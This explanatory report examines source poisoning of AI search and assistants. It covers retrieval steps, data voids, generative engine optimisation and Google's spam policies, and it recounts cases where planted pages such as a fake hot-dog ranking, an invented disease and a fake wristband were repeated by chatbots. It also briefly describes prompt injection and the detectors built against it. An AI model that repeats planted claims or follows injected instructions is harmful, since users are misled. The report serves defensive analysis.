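# Can AI providers' fixes for planted web content keep pace with cheap manipulation?

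## How a web page gets into an AI answer

Source poisoning is the practice of placing false or slanted content on the web so that an AI system repeats it in its answers. It depends on the ability of many AI assistants to search the web. The large language model that writes an assistant's answers is trained on a fixed body of text and has no information about later events. Providers (companies that run AI assistants or AI search products, such as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity) therefore connect the model to a search engine. In a step called retrieval, the system searches the web and passes pages or parts of pages to the model. Retrieval keeps answers current, but it also gives anyone who can publish a web page some chance of influencing what the assistant tells other people.

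Suppose someone asks an assistant which workshop in the small town of Port Allard is best at repairing antique barometers. Nobody has reviewed the town's barometer repairers, and the only web page on the subject is a ranking written by the owner of one workshop, Finch's. It puts Finch's first because of a regional craft prize that does not exist. The ranking is a planted page, and its planted claim is that Finch's won the prize.

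### From the question to the citations

The system first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on recent events, current prices, or details of organisations, people and products that may have changed. It answers from its training on stable matters such as mathematics or established science. The Port Allard question calls for a search. An outsider cannot directly control this decision but can choose a subject obscure enough to trigger a search, then get people to ask about it. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, described manipulators who built websites around a little-used phrase and then spread the phrase elsewhere so that curious people would look it up. The provider can decline to write an answer. In *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), Google says that it designed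 AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its results page, to appear only where it has high confidence in their quality, and that they may not appear for breaking news.

AI systems often write their own search queries based on the user's question. Google describes a "query fan-out" in its guide for website owners. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, the model also generates searches such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses an outside search engine, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. It may also use saved facts about the user, such as a vegan diet.

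An outsider therefore cannot know the exact wording of the search, but this gives users only limited protection. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a long report from the results. They found that differently worded questions on one topic often led to the same few pages. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. A provider can make the system run more searches, including searches for independent confirmation, but these add little if they return the same pages.

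The queries go to an index, a stored catalogue of web pages, and a ranking system orders the matches. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary search results with a snippet, the few lines of text under a link. Outsiders influence this step as they influenced search engines before, by making a page look relevant and reputable or by publishing on a site that already ranks well. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, a search of the open web is not guaranteed to return a given page. Providers can demote or remove pages and filter out spam. Anthropic also lets developers who build on Claude limit its searches to approved domains or exclude specific ones.

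Not every provider controls the ranking, however. ChatGPT sometimes relies on outside search companies, and OpenAI may send queries from its business and university customers to Microsoft's Bing. In such cases OpenAI can filter the results, but the search company has to fix any flaw in the ranking.

The system then passes text to the model, sometimes only the snippets and sometimes whole pages. A planted sentence makes up a much larger share of a snippet than of a long forum thread. Outsiders control the wording of what they post and, on some sites, its position on the page. Providers can filter the text before the model receives it. In the newer versions of Anthropic's tool, for example, Claude writes and runs code that discards irrelevant search results. Anthropic presents this as a way to reduce text processing. It would do little for the person in Port Allard, because a page that ranks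 the town's barometer repairers is highly relevant.

The model writes its answer from this material. At this stage, the outsider's influence depends on how persuasive the text is to a language model. The provider can train the model to weigh sources, or to warn the user when there is little evidence. Google wrote in 2025 that it rewards the model behind AI Mode, its more conversational search product, for statements that are likely to be accurate and that the model's inputs support. Only the reward for accuracy helps against source poisoning, since the page from Finch's fully supports the statement that Finch's won a prize.

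The last step is adding citations. Anthropic's tool returns the address and title of each cited page with up to 150 characters of its text. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect. Outsiders can make a citation look more trustworthy than it is by getting their text onto a respectable site, and providers can add information about who wrote the text. In May, Budaraju (2026) announced changes of this kind for Google in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*. Search Engine Land reported that Google's AI features will name the creator as well as the website when they cite social media or online discussions.

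Because a planted page can fail at any of these steps, Zhang and colleagues record separately whether the planted text reached the model (exposure), whether the report cited the page, and whether the report named what the attacker wanted named (mention). In their experiments no mention occurred without exposure, which gives a simple relation:

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention | exposure]

Suppose the page from Finch's reaches the model in 60 of 100 runs, and the answer names Finch's in 30 of those 60. The mention rate is then 30% over all runs and 50% over runs with exposure, meaning those in which the page reached the model. A reader who does not know which rate a study reports can misjudge the danger badly. The two factors also need different fixes, since better ranking lowers exposure, while a more sceptical model lowers the rate of mention after exposure.

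### Data voids, user-generated content and optimisation

The Port Allard question falls into a data void, meaning that the web holds few or no reliable pages on it, so one new page can dominate the results. Golebiewski, who worked on Bing, coined the term in 2018. He and boyd gave the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people, for which search engines returned mostly machine-generated pages on topics such as weather and property. They wrote that someone with a new website and a little search optimisation could reach the first page of results with relative ease. Some voids last for years, while others open for a few hours when news breaks about a place that nobody had searched for before.

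Google ran into this problem soon after it launched AI Overviews to all US users in May 2024. People asked how many rocks they should eat, and the system answered from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google explained in *AI Overviews*, a post about these errors, that hardly any other website had addressed the question. It has since limited AI Overviews on such searches. Golebiewski and boyd argue that someone has to write a good page to fill the gap, because if the bad page is only deleted, new malicious content can take its place just as easily.

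On popular subjects, a new page will probably rank too low to be noticed among the many that already exist, but an outsider can instead add a few words to a page that already ranks well. Reddit threads, Wikipedia articles and other user-generated content allow this by design. Across 176 questions, Zhang and colleagues found that such pages made up 17–23% of the addresses that three openly available research agents retrieved, and 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research. A provider could exclude all user-generated content, but it would lose first-hand experience that exists only on forums. In 2024, Google limited the use of forums in answers that could mislead rather than dropping them.

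Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or placing content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, cite or recommend it. *GEO* (2023), the paper that introduced the idea, reported that such methods could raise a source's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%, and that adding citations, quotations and statistics helped significantly. These methods do not require false claims. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) develops ways to rewrite pages for visibility and also checks whether the AI system's answers remain useful. Google tells site owners in its guide that many GEO "hacks" do not work and that seeking inauthentic mentions across the web is less helpful than it might seem. But honest and dishonest barometer repairers can both add statistics to a page, so a filter that penalised this style would penalise both, whether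 or not their statistics were true.

### Retrieval and training data

A planted page can also reach a model more slowly, through training data. Models learn from text gathered from the web, and false text in that collection can alter what a later model produces even without a search. *ToxicRAG* (2026) distinguishes poisoning of training data, which changes the model's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned), from poisoning at retrieval, which changes only the outside documents and needs no retraining.

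A web page can affect AI answers faster through retrieval than through training. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT repeated his joke article about hot-dog eating within 24 hours. Training data takes effect only when a provider trains and releases another model. Retrieval is also faster to fix. Once a provider drops a page from its search results, the next search no longer returns it, but a claim that a model absorbed in training remains after the page is gone. Source poisoning, as defined above, concerns the retrieval route. It can be hard to tell from the outside which route produced a false answer, or whether anyone planted it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) notes that models also repeat common falsehoods when nobody has attacked them. A sound test compares answers with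 and without the planted page.

### False claims and hidden instructions

The page from Finch's contains a lie but no instructions for the assistant. If it also included a line telling AI systems to recommend Finch's and ignore its competitors, that line would be a prompt injection, meaning text in outside content that instructs the model to do something the user did not ask for. Planted lies and prompt injections can produce the same bad recommendation, and journalists often call both "hacking" AI, but they need different defences.

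Software can look for injections because they contain instructions to the model, which don't belong in a page about barometers. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to read the user's question together with the retrieved text and flag instructions that did not fit. On 659 test records, it caught 99.4% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of the harmless texts. Those records were synthetic and much like the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would detect attackers who adapt. When Rai tried it on PoisonedRAG, an outside benchmark made up of fluent false passages, the detection rate fell to nearly zero. This failure is more likely to generalise, because the model is designed to find instructions and a false sentence about a prize contains none.

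*Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports similar results for a different kind of checker. The checker reliably detected overt poisoning, scoring 96.8% on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. Detection was close to impossible when the attacker had only altered a fact in an otherwise normal text, and adjusting thresholds did not help. The checker would have needed knowledge of the world from another source.

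OpenAI also sees limits in filters that screen incoming text. The most effective injections now resemble the tricks swindlers use on people, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares spotting them to "detecting a lie or misinformation". The company therefore tries to limit the damage a deceived assistant can do, for example by blocking the transmission of private data or asking the user to confirm it. This makes sense when the danger is an action the assistant might take, but it gives little protection against a planted claim, which does its harm when the user reads the answer and believes it.

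### What a single answer hides

A person who typed the Port Allard question into a traditional search engine would have seen a link to Finch's own website, followed by weather pages and a business directory. They could have told from the address that the claim came from Finch's, and from the poor results that nobody else had anything to add. An assistant turns the same material into a fluent sentence that names Finch's as the town's prize-winning repairer. Germain says that in an AI answer the AI company itself is talking to the user, whereas a list of links points to someone else's page.

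Citations restore part of this information for those who open them. Germain says few people do, though in the interview he does not name the studies behind that claim. A single link after a sentence looks the same whether fifty independent pages agree with it or none does, and three links may lead to pages that copied one another. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* advises users to check important information in more than one place, and offers a filter that shows only web links. In 2018, under 3% of Bing queries led anyone past the first page of links, but that page still let readers compare sources before settling on an answer.

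### Three meanings of "fixed"

When a provider says it has fixed such a problem, it means at least that the false answer no longer appears. Anyone can check this by asking the question several times, since answers vary from run to run. It is harder to find out why the answer disappeared. The provider may have removed the page or stopped showing an AI answer for that question. Or journalists may have written about the hoax and filled the data void, in which case the system may be just as easy to fool as before.

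A stronger claim is that the technique no longer works. Google made a claim of this sort in 2024, when it wrote that it does not simply fix queries one by one and listed changes meant to cover broad sets of searches, including new ones. Testing that claim requires a new planted page of the same design, on a subject the provider has not heard about, because repeating the rocks question cannot test it.

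The broadest meaning is that manipulation in general has become rarer or more expensive. Showing this requires figures on how often planted claims reach real users and what it costs to get them there. Google's 2024 post reports content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview, but that rate counts harmful or obscene material, not false claims as such. Success against one technique isn't enough evidence either, because manipulators can move to another channel. If Google kept every self-published ranking out of its answers and the same sellers turned to paid videos with equal success, users would see as many planted claims as before.

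## What the providers have promised and written into policy

In February 2026, after Germain published the results of his hot-dog test, Google said that its ranking systems keep search results "99% spam-free". Google also relies on ranking for much of the protection of its AI answers. In its guide for website owners, it says that its AI features depend on its core ranking systems, which favour high-quality content, and on other systems that block spam. A planted page that these systems catch does not reach the model.

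A statement like this is good evidence of where a company is directing its effort but much weaker evidence of results, because outsiders cannot check the 99% figure without knowing how Google calculated it.

### What 99% would mean for an AI answer

Suppose the figure means that one search result in a hundred is spam. Suppose also that an AI answer draws on ten results, and that each has a 1% chance of being spam regardless of the other nine. The chance that at least one of the ten is spam is then:

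1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

About 9.6% of answers would touch spam, even though 99% of results were clean.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because spammers concentrate on profitable subjects and the several searches behind one answer often return the same pages. If each answer's ten results were either all spam or all clean, only 1% of answers would have spam among their results, but those answers would have only spam. If no answer had more than one spam result, 10% of answers would have spam among their results. The 99% figure is therefore consistent with any share of answers from 1% to 10%. None of these figures measures how often answers are false, since a model can read a spam page without repeating it.

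It is also unknown whether Google counted every result once or gave more weight to results that more people see. If it weighted them, popular searches would dominate the average, and searches for barometer repair in Port Allard would hardly affect it. Suppose that one search in a thousand falls into a data void where every result is a planted page. Those searches would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the overall spam rate, so Google could keep its results 99% spam-free even if every answer in those voids rested on planted pages.

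The 99% figure also depends on what counts as spam. If Google counts only the spam its own systems recognise, a planted page that fools those systems is included in the spam-free 99%. Human reviewers could correct for this by checking a random sample of results, but they would have to investigate whether the claims were true, which takes far longer than spotting a page full of casino links.

### The wording added in May 2026

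On 15 May 2026 Google changed the definition of spam in its web search policy to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". The earlier definition did not mention AI, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*, which relied on Search Engine Land for the comparison. Because the new definition covers attempts, a planted page can break the policy even if no AI answer repeats it.

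Google says in *Latest documentation updates*, a log of changes to its advice for website owners, that it made the update to clarify that its spam policies apply to all of Google Search. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports Google's position that the language only clarifies rules it already enforced. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, also found no new rules in the update.

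If that account is right, the rules already covered AI answers in February, when Google repeated the hot-dog article, so the new sentence cannot count as a fix for what Germain did. It may still discourage some people. PPC Land points out that agencies selling manufactured brand mentions can no longer say that Google's documentation doesn't mention AI answers.

The new sentence also applies only to Google Search. It does not mention Gemini, Google's separate assistant, which Germain fooled too. Gemini may benefit indirectly where it relies on the same search results, but Google does not promise this in its spam policy.

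The penalties are the same ones that already applied to ordinary search results. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, though outsiders usually cannot tell a penalty from an ordinary change in ranking. Google finds violations mostly through automated systems, and human reviewers can also impose a penalty known as a manual action. In April 2026 Google added that it may use spam reports from the public as grounds for manual action, so a report from a competing workshop in Port Allard could lead to one against Finch's page. If a site keeps trying to get around the rules, Google may remove more of its pages or exclude it from some search features.

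### One false article on its author's own site

Google lists sixteen spam practices in its policy, followed by other grounds for demoting or removing pages. Most of the sixteen involve a technical trick, a large number of pages or the misuse of someone else's site. The page from Finch's involves none of these.

| Rule in Google's policy | What it targets | Does it cover the page from Finch's? |
|---|---|---|
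| Cloaking | Showing search engines different content from what visitors see | No, everyone sees the same page |
| Hidden text | Text placed for search engines that visitors cannot easily see | No, the false claim is in plain view |
| Scaled content abuse | Many pages made mainly to manipulate rankings | No, there is one page |
| Link spam | Links bought, exchanged or created mainly for ranking | No, unless Finch's also arranges such links |
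| Scraping | Content taken from other sites to manipulate rankings | No, the owner wrote the ranking |
| Site reputation policy | Outside content that exploits a host site's standing | No, Finch's owns the site |
| Scam and fraud | Deception that includes false information about a business | Probably, because the prize does not exist |

Google's rule on scams and fraud comes closest. It covers "intentionally displaying false information about a business or service", and Google says it uses automated systems to keep fraudulent pages out of its results. An invented prize fits that wording, but Google's examples are more serious: impostors who trick customers into paying the wrong party, and sites that pretend to offer a company's customer support. It isn't clear that Google would treat a barometer repairer's made-up prize the same way. The hot-dog article fits even less well, since a reporter's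 eating record is neither a business nor a service, though Google could argue that the article attracted visitors "on false pretenses", which the rule also covers.

Google can remove the Finch's page even though it doesn't exactly match a listed practice, because its general definition of spam covers techniques used to deceive users and it reserves the right to act against practices that are not on the list. But the page is hard to find. Software can detect cloaking by comparing the version of a page served to a search engine with the version served to a visitor, and it can detect mass-produced pages because they resemble one another, while a single false sentence about a craft prize has no such trait.

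Google's rules are clearer on pages produced in bulk. In its guide, Google tells website owners that making a separate page for every way people might phrase a search, including the extra searches its AI model generates, breaks the rule on scaled content if the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. Google's staff seem most worried about volume. In Search Engine Journal's *Prediction*, the search consultant Lily Ray reports that Google's Gary Illyes told a conference in Barcelona in October that scaled content was becoming more of a problem than link spam. Better detection of mass-produced pages would help against spam in general, but a manipulator may need only one page in a data void.

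Now suppose that Finch's deletes the prize and just ranks itself first. The page is slanted but states no false facts, and Google does not list self-ranking as a spam practice. The closest thing to a rule is a remark in the guide discouraging inauthentic mentions. PPC Land describes this remark as part of the spam policy, but Google offers it only as advice about what website owners can ignore. Google may still be acting on such pages without a specific rule, since *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI Overviews now cite them less often.

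Rules written for ordinary search can miss some ways of influencing a language model, such as paid mentions. Google forbids paying for articles with links that help the linked site rank higher in search results. Ray reports that several companies openly sell mentions and places in rankings to influence AI answers. The link rule covers those placements only if they include such links, but a language model can pick up a company's name from an article with no links. For such articles, Google has to rely on its general ban on manipulating AI responses.

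In October 2026 Google also revised its advice on what makes content helpful. According to Ray, Google now calls fake authors a form of deception and lists invented credentials and AI-generated portraits as signs of a low-quality page. This could help against a planted review by an expert who does not exist, but not against a ranking that the owner of Finch's signs with his real name.

### Press releases, forums and the European exception

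A planted claim is more convincing on a respected site than on its author's own site. Google introduced its site reputation policy in 2024 to stop outsiders from placing content on a trusted site mainly to exploit that site's ranking. One example in the policy is a medical site hosting an advertising page about the "best casinos".

Google says that several kinds of site, such as press-release services, forums, comment sections and news sites that republish one another's reports, do not in themselves violate this policy. Penalising a forum for publishing what its members write would make little sense. But an outsider can use these sites to plant a claim, and Zhang and colleagues found that research agents retrieve a good deal of user-generated content.

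Other parts of the policy close some of the gap. Google's rule on user-generated spam covers spammy forum posts, blog comments and accounts on hosting services. It does not say what makes a post spammy, so that depends on the general definition. A forum post in which the owner of Finch's poses as a delighted customer would qualify because it deceives readers and tries to manipulate the AI response, but it may look exactly like a real customer's post. The rule on link spam covers press releases distributed on other sites with links worded to improve ranking. If a release contains a false claim but no such links, only the general definition and the rule on fraud could apply.

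Google's policy is worded broadly enough to let it act against nearly every form of source poisoning in its search results. The broad wording also makes the policy hard to test, and Google does not commit to finding a given share of planted pages or removing them within a given time.

The site reputation policy also works differently in the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) explains that manual actions under this policy have had no effect on results shown to users there since 30 August 2026. Google also promised to lift earlier penalties for those users. It may instead treat the offending part of a site as separate, so that it gradually comes to rank on its own merits rather than the host's reputation, but this separation isn't automatic.

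The change followed discussions with the European Commission, which had opened an investigation in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the conduct of very large online platforms. In *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam*, Google called the investigation misguided and noted that a German court had dismissed a similar claim against the policy. In its August statement, Google repeated its concern that an overly broad reading of the law could prevent it from dealing with real threats to search results. Google has an interest in making this argument, since the dispute is about its power over other companies' websites. Under the change, if a newspaper in Port Allard hosts the ranking from Finch's and Google imposes a manual action, the penalty affects the search results a reader sees in Toronto but not in Paris. AI answers that rely on those results may differ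 in the same way.

The exception covers only this policy, so Google's rules on fraud, cloaking and scaled content still apply in Europe. But Search Engine Journal reports that in August Google also shortened its list of examples of site reputation abuse and added a note that it may not act in some cases.

### Spam updates

Google's written rules matter only if its systems can find the pages that break them. Those systems run all the time, and Google announces a spam update when it makes a notable improvement to them. Some updates improve SpamBrain, its AI-based spam-prevention system, so that it can recognise new types of spam.

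Google released four spam updates between January and October 2026, compared with one in all of 2025. The March update took less than a day to roll out. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's November 2026 Core Update Starts Rolling Out* (2026), the updates of 24 June and 18 August took two to three days each, and the one that began on 24 September took nearly two weeks.

The dates of these updates are public, but Google has disclosed very little about what the updates were meant to catch. When the June update began, PPC Land (2026) noted that Google had not named the categories of spam involved. Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026), an entry on its public dashboard, gives only the update's dates and its scope, which was worldwide and in all languages. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026), Google called the September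 update "normal" and declined to tell a reporter what share of searches it had affected.

The June update was the first spam update after the May wording, but Google has not said that it was meant to enforce that wording. Google also released a core update, a broad revision of its ranking systems, between 21 May and 2 June. If a planted page disappeared from AI answers between mid-May and the end of June, the cause could have been either update or something else.

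Earlier rules took a long time to become working protections. According to PPC Land, Google announced its site reputation policy in March 2024 and issued the first manual penalties that May, but was still developing automated detection in 2025. Link spam took much longer. Google introduced Penguin, its best-known update against manipulative links, in 2012, and did not use SpamBrain to detect link spam until December 2022. PPC Land expects a similar delay for manufactured mentions in AI answers, since Google has less experience detecting them. Google's long work on links may shorten that delay, but the likelihood of one is a reason to doubt that the new wording in May changed much by June.

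Google's own staff have not offered a timetable. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports what Mueller, who advises website owners on Google's behalf, told an interviewer in October about cheap tactics such as publishing rankings to appear in AI search. He said the systems would eventually catch up, so people should not use those tactics. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to be visible in search for many years, but it promises users very little because no delay could prove it wrong. A planted claim about a product launch or an election may need to survive for only a few days.

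### Warnings and withheld answers

Providers also rely on users to be cautious. OpenAI warns about faulty citations, and Google advises users to look in more than one place. These measures are easier to check than a claim about spam rates, because one only has to see whether the warning is there.

General warnings are weak because they are the same for every answer. Someone who asks for the capital of France gets the same advice as someone who asks about barometers in Port Allard, although many independent sources support the first answer and only a single page by an interested party supports the second. A warning that the only source was written by the business it recommends would be far more useful, but the system would have to identify who wrote the page and detect that nobody else had confirmed the claim. The creator names that Google announced in May provide part of this information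 for social media and online discussions, but users must draw the conclusion themselves.

Google also lets people choose "preferred sources", sites they want to see more often, and began introducing the feature in AI Overviews and AI Mode on 27 May 2026. This may help a reader who trusts a particular newspaper on national politics. But in a data void there is usually no preferred source to show, because none has written about the subject.

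The surest protection in a data void is to give no AI answer, and Google said in 2025 that it showed AI Overviews only when its confidence was high. By November 2026, however, they appeared on about 80% of Google searches, including some with no ordinary results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026). An AI answer to a search without results is hard to reconcile with a cautious policy on data voids, although some of these answers may be harmless, such as those that only correct a typing error, and Google's confidence may have risen as its models improved. Google had also removed the AI Overviews label from some of these answers, according to the same report, which makes it harder for readers to know when to be cautious.

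### OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

Google's penalties do not apply to other providers. Even if Google removed Finch's page from its own index, ChatGPT or Claude could still find it through another search index.

OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment when the BBC returned to the subject in May 2026. That doesn't show that they lack protections, but outsiders have only their product documentation to rely on. Outsiders can test some of OpenAI's measures against prompt injection, such as asking for confirmation before an assistant sends private data, but these measures don't address planted claims.

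When ChatGPT relies on Bing, Microsoft would have to make at least part of any promise about the quality of the results. PPC Land reports that Bing and Google both indicated in February 2026 that they consider it cloaking to make separate versions of a page for AI systems. Outsiders can detect this by comparing the versions, but the rule doesn't cover a page that shows the same false claim to everyone.

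Anthropic lets developers limit Claude's searches to approved sites. This is a more definite control, and anyone who uses it can test whether the restriction holds. For an application that answers questions about medicines, a list of health agencies would exclude nearly all planted pages, but the same method would leave the person in Port Allard without an answer. The developer also has to choose the sites and keep the list up to date.

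## Demonstrations by one person, and what happened when they were repeated

The best-known test of these protections took about 20 minutes. In early 2026 Thomas Germain wrote "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website, which gets little traffic. He ranked himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that does not exist. He filled the rest of the list with real reporters who had agreed to appear and others he had made up. He already had the website, so the test required little besides his time.

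Within 24 hours, the Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Gemini's text was almost word for word his own. Claude did not repeat the ranking, and Gizmodo leaves open whether it was better at judging the page or just slower to pick it up. Discounting the page would be a real protection, but if the page never reached the model, Claude might have repeated the ranking in the same test a week later.

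Some of the answers noted that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire. Bruce Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* relays Germain's account that the systems seemed to take the article more seriously for a while afterwards. This suggests that the added line had an effect, but answers vary from run to run, and he had no unchanged copy of the page for comparison.

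Germain also wrote a ranking of the traffic police officers best at Hula-Hooping, all of them invented. When he described it in his interview with Scientific American, the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched for it. The AI Overview drew on his website and named a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly used hoops to direct traffic. This small test is in one way better evidence than the famous one, because someone other than Germain ran it. She ran it after the BBC had published his findings and Google had told him it was working on the problem.

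### A championship with two sources

Germain's page was the only source for its claim. *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, published by Ron Stoner in April 2026, describes a test in which a false claim appeared to have two sources. Stoner declared himself world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a 1994 card game that has no world championship as far as he knows. He spent about $12 on a web domain and about 20 minutes on the work. He used the new site to publish a press release, written by a language model, about his supposed victory in Munich. He then added a paragraph about the title to Wikipedia's article on the game, citing only the press release.

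Stoner wrote both pages, but a reader or model that finds them sees an encyclopedia and a news item that agree. He asked "a few" language models who the champion was and reports that several leading ones gave his name. In his text, he doesn't identify the models or say how often he asked.

The Wikipedia paragraph stayed up from early 2025 until late April 2026, and it disappeared within minutes of Stoner's post. Stoner meant to test retrieval, but the paragraph was up for so long that some of the models may have learned the claim in training, since Wikipedia is in nearly every large collection of training data. He raises this himself as a further danger. Asking the same models with web search switched off would have helped to show whether they had learned the claim in training or found it by searching.

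It is also unclear whether he needed Wikipedia at all. In a thread about the post on the technology forum Hacker News, *I won a championship that doesn't exist*, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that in September 2024 he had named a whale in a Californian harbour "Teresa T" with one blog entry and a video caption. He said that for some weeks any assistant with web search gave that name, and another reader found that Google still did in 2026. However, Willison's blog is well read, and several readers argued that because the whale had no other name, it is now called Teresa T, which would make the claim true.

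The thread itself then entered Google's answers. About five hours after Willison's comment, a reader asked Google who had named the whale. Google replied that the naming was a way to create a "championship that doesn't exist", a phrase from the thread's title that has nothing to do with whales. Nobody had planned this, and it suggests that fresh forum comments can affect an answer within hours.

### An invented eye disease

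Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how language models come to repeat loose mentions on the web as fact. In early 2024 her team made up bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two preprints (research papers not yet peer reviewed). By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched.

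The papers contained several signs that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the funding was credited to the Lord of the Rings, and at least one paper stated in its text that it was entirely made up. A system that weighed the full text should have rejected it. The sources don't establish whether the models received the full text, a snippet or only the title, so the failure could have been in retrieval or in the models' judgement.

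Some of the false answers came only when people asked about bixonimania by name, which few patients would do, but others came from questions about symptoms. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the assistants first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. The planted claim had filled a small gap in the established medical literature without displacing that literature.

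The preprint server has since taken both papers down, but doing so did not remove the pages that had already repeated their claims. Other researchers had cited the papers, and a peer-reviewed article had called bixonimania an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes these mentions made the assistants treat the disease as better established.

### A wristband on Chinese state television

On 15 March 2026 the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) devoted part of its annual consumer-rights show to the Apollo-9, an invented fitness wristband that supposedly had "quantum entanglement sensing" and could measure blood sugar. According to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), an industry insider made it up in an afternoon at CCTV's request, using Liqing, a GEO program that anyone could buy on a Chinese shopping site. Three-month subscriptions to services of this kind cost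 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (roughly $520 to $4,765).

The program produced reviews from invented consumers and experts. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, a China Daily report, says that there were more than a dozen promotional articles and that two mainstream AI models recommended the wristband within hours. According to China Media Project, several platforms were recommending it three days later.

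TechRepublic's *China Probe* reports that the testers asked two chatbots to recommend smart health bracelets, and that both ranked the Apollo-9 among the top choices. People shop for wristbands far more often than they look up reporters who eat hot dogs, and many real products compete for a place in the answer. If the result is sound, the method works outside data voids too. It is also the hardest of these results to check, because CCTV did not name the chatbots and a television show has reason to broadcast the attempts that succeeded. China Media Project adds that state media were already campaigning about "AI poisoning" as a threat for the authorities to control. The campaign doesn't make the result false, but it is a reason to want an independent repeat.

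The providers' replies did little to clear this up. ByteDance said such systems did not affect its chatbot, Doubao, and Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement could be true even if Qwen had recommended the Apollo-9, because a planted page changes the model's input without changing its reasoning ability.

China had no rules specifically on GEO. Cheng reports that the market regulator had promised more work on digital advertising, including AI-generated content, and that a trade-association official called for a law against polluting AI sources and a "white list" of trusted ones. Existing law may already apply. In The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), Beijing law professor Xie Yongjiang regards GEO content as stealth advertising, since Chinese law requires advertisements to be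 identifiable. Such a rule could deter companies that sell GEO services, but it would not help a chatbot recognise an unlabelled advertisement.

### Did the false answers go away?

Gizmodo repeated Germain's test after his article came out. It asked Google which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, and the AI Overview replied that no prominent ones were known for it. After further questions, Google's system described a misinformation case without naming Germain. ChatGPT first gave a list of famous reporters, which it labelled hypothetical. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT named Germain, said the claim was not real, and linked to his page and several follow-ups. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) reported a check, published on 23 February, in which ChatGPT no longer used his page.

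The reports do not all agree. A day later, The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026), a newsletter item, stated that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. Gizmodo deserves more weight because it published the question and the answer. But one answer without the planted claim is weak evidence of a fix. If a product still repeated the claim in a quarter of runs, three answers in a row would omit it 42% of the time (0.75³ ≈ 0.42).

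Even if the hot-dog answer was gone for good, that shows only that it was "fixed" in the weakest of the three senses, in which this false answer no longer appears. Google's new answer referred to reports of AI systems being tricked into naming a fictional champion, and ChatGPT linked to such reports. Journalists had filled the data void that made the hoax possible by exposing it. Google may also have changed something, but Gizmodo would have seen much the same result if Google had changed nothing.

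The Apollo-9 wristband followed a similar course. The Star reports that chatbots still recommended it to some users a day after the broadcast, though most soon described it as fake. The blogger aritang attributes the correction to the news coverage, which had become the main source on the wristband.

News coverage of a false answer can also lead an AI system to repeat it. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews advised people to put glue on pizza. Fortune (2024) reports that when The Verge checked later, Google gave the same advice again and cited a Business Insider article about the original error. A system that matches words without accounting for why a page mentions them can treat a debunking as support for the false claim.

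Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article that put her first in a later contest, but the assistant (Germain could not remember whether it was Google's or ChatGPT) still named him. That answer was itself a planted claim, which had filled the void before she published. Germain thinks his own page had an advantage because the BBC and several blogs had written about it. His explanation is plausible, so her failure is not evidence of a fix in any of the three senses.

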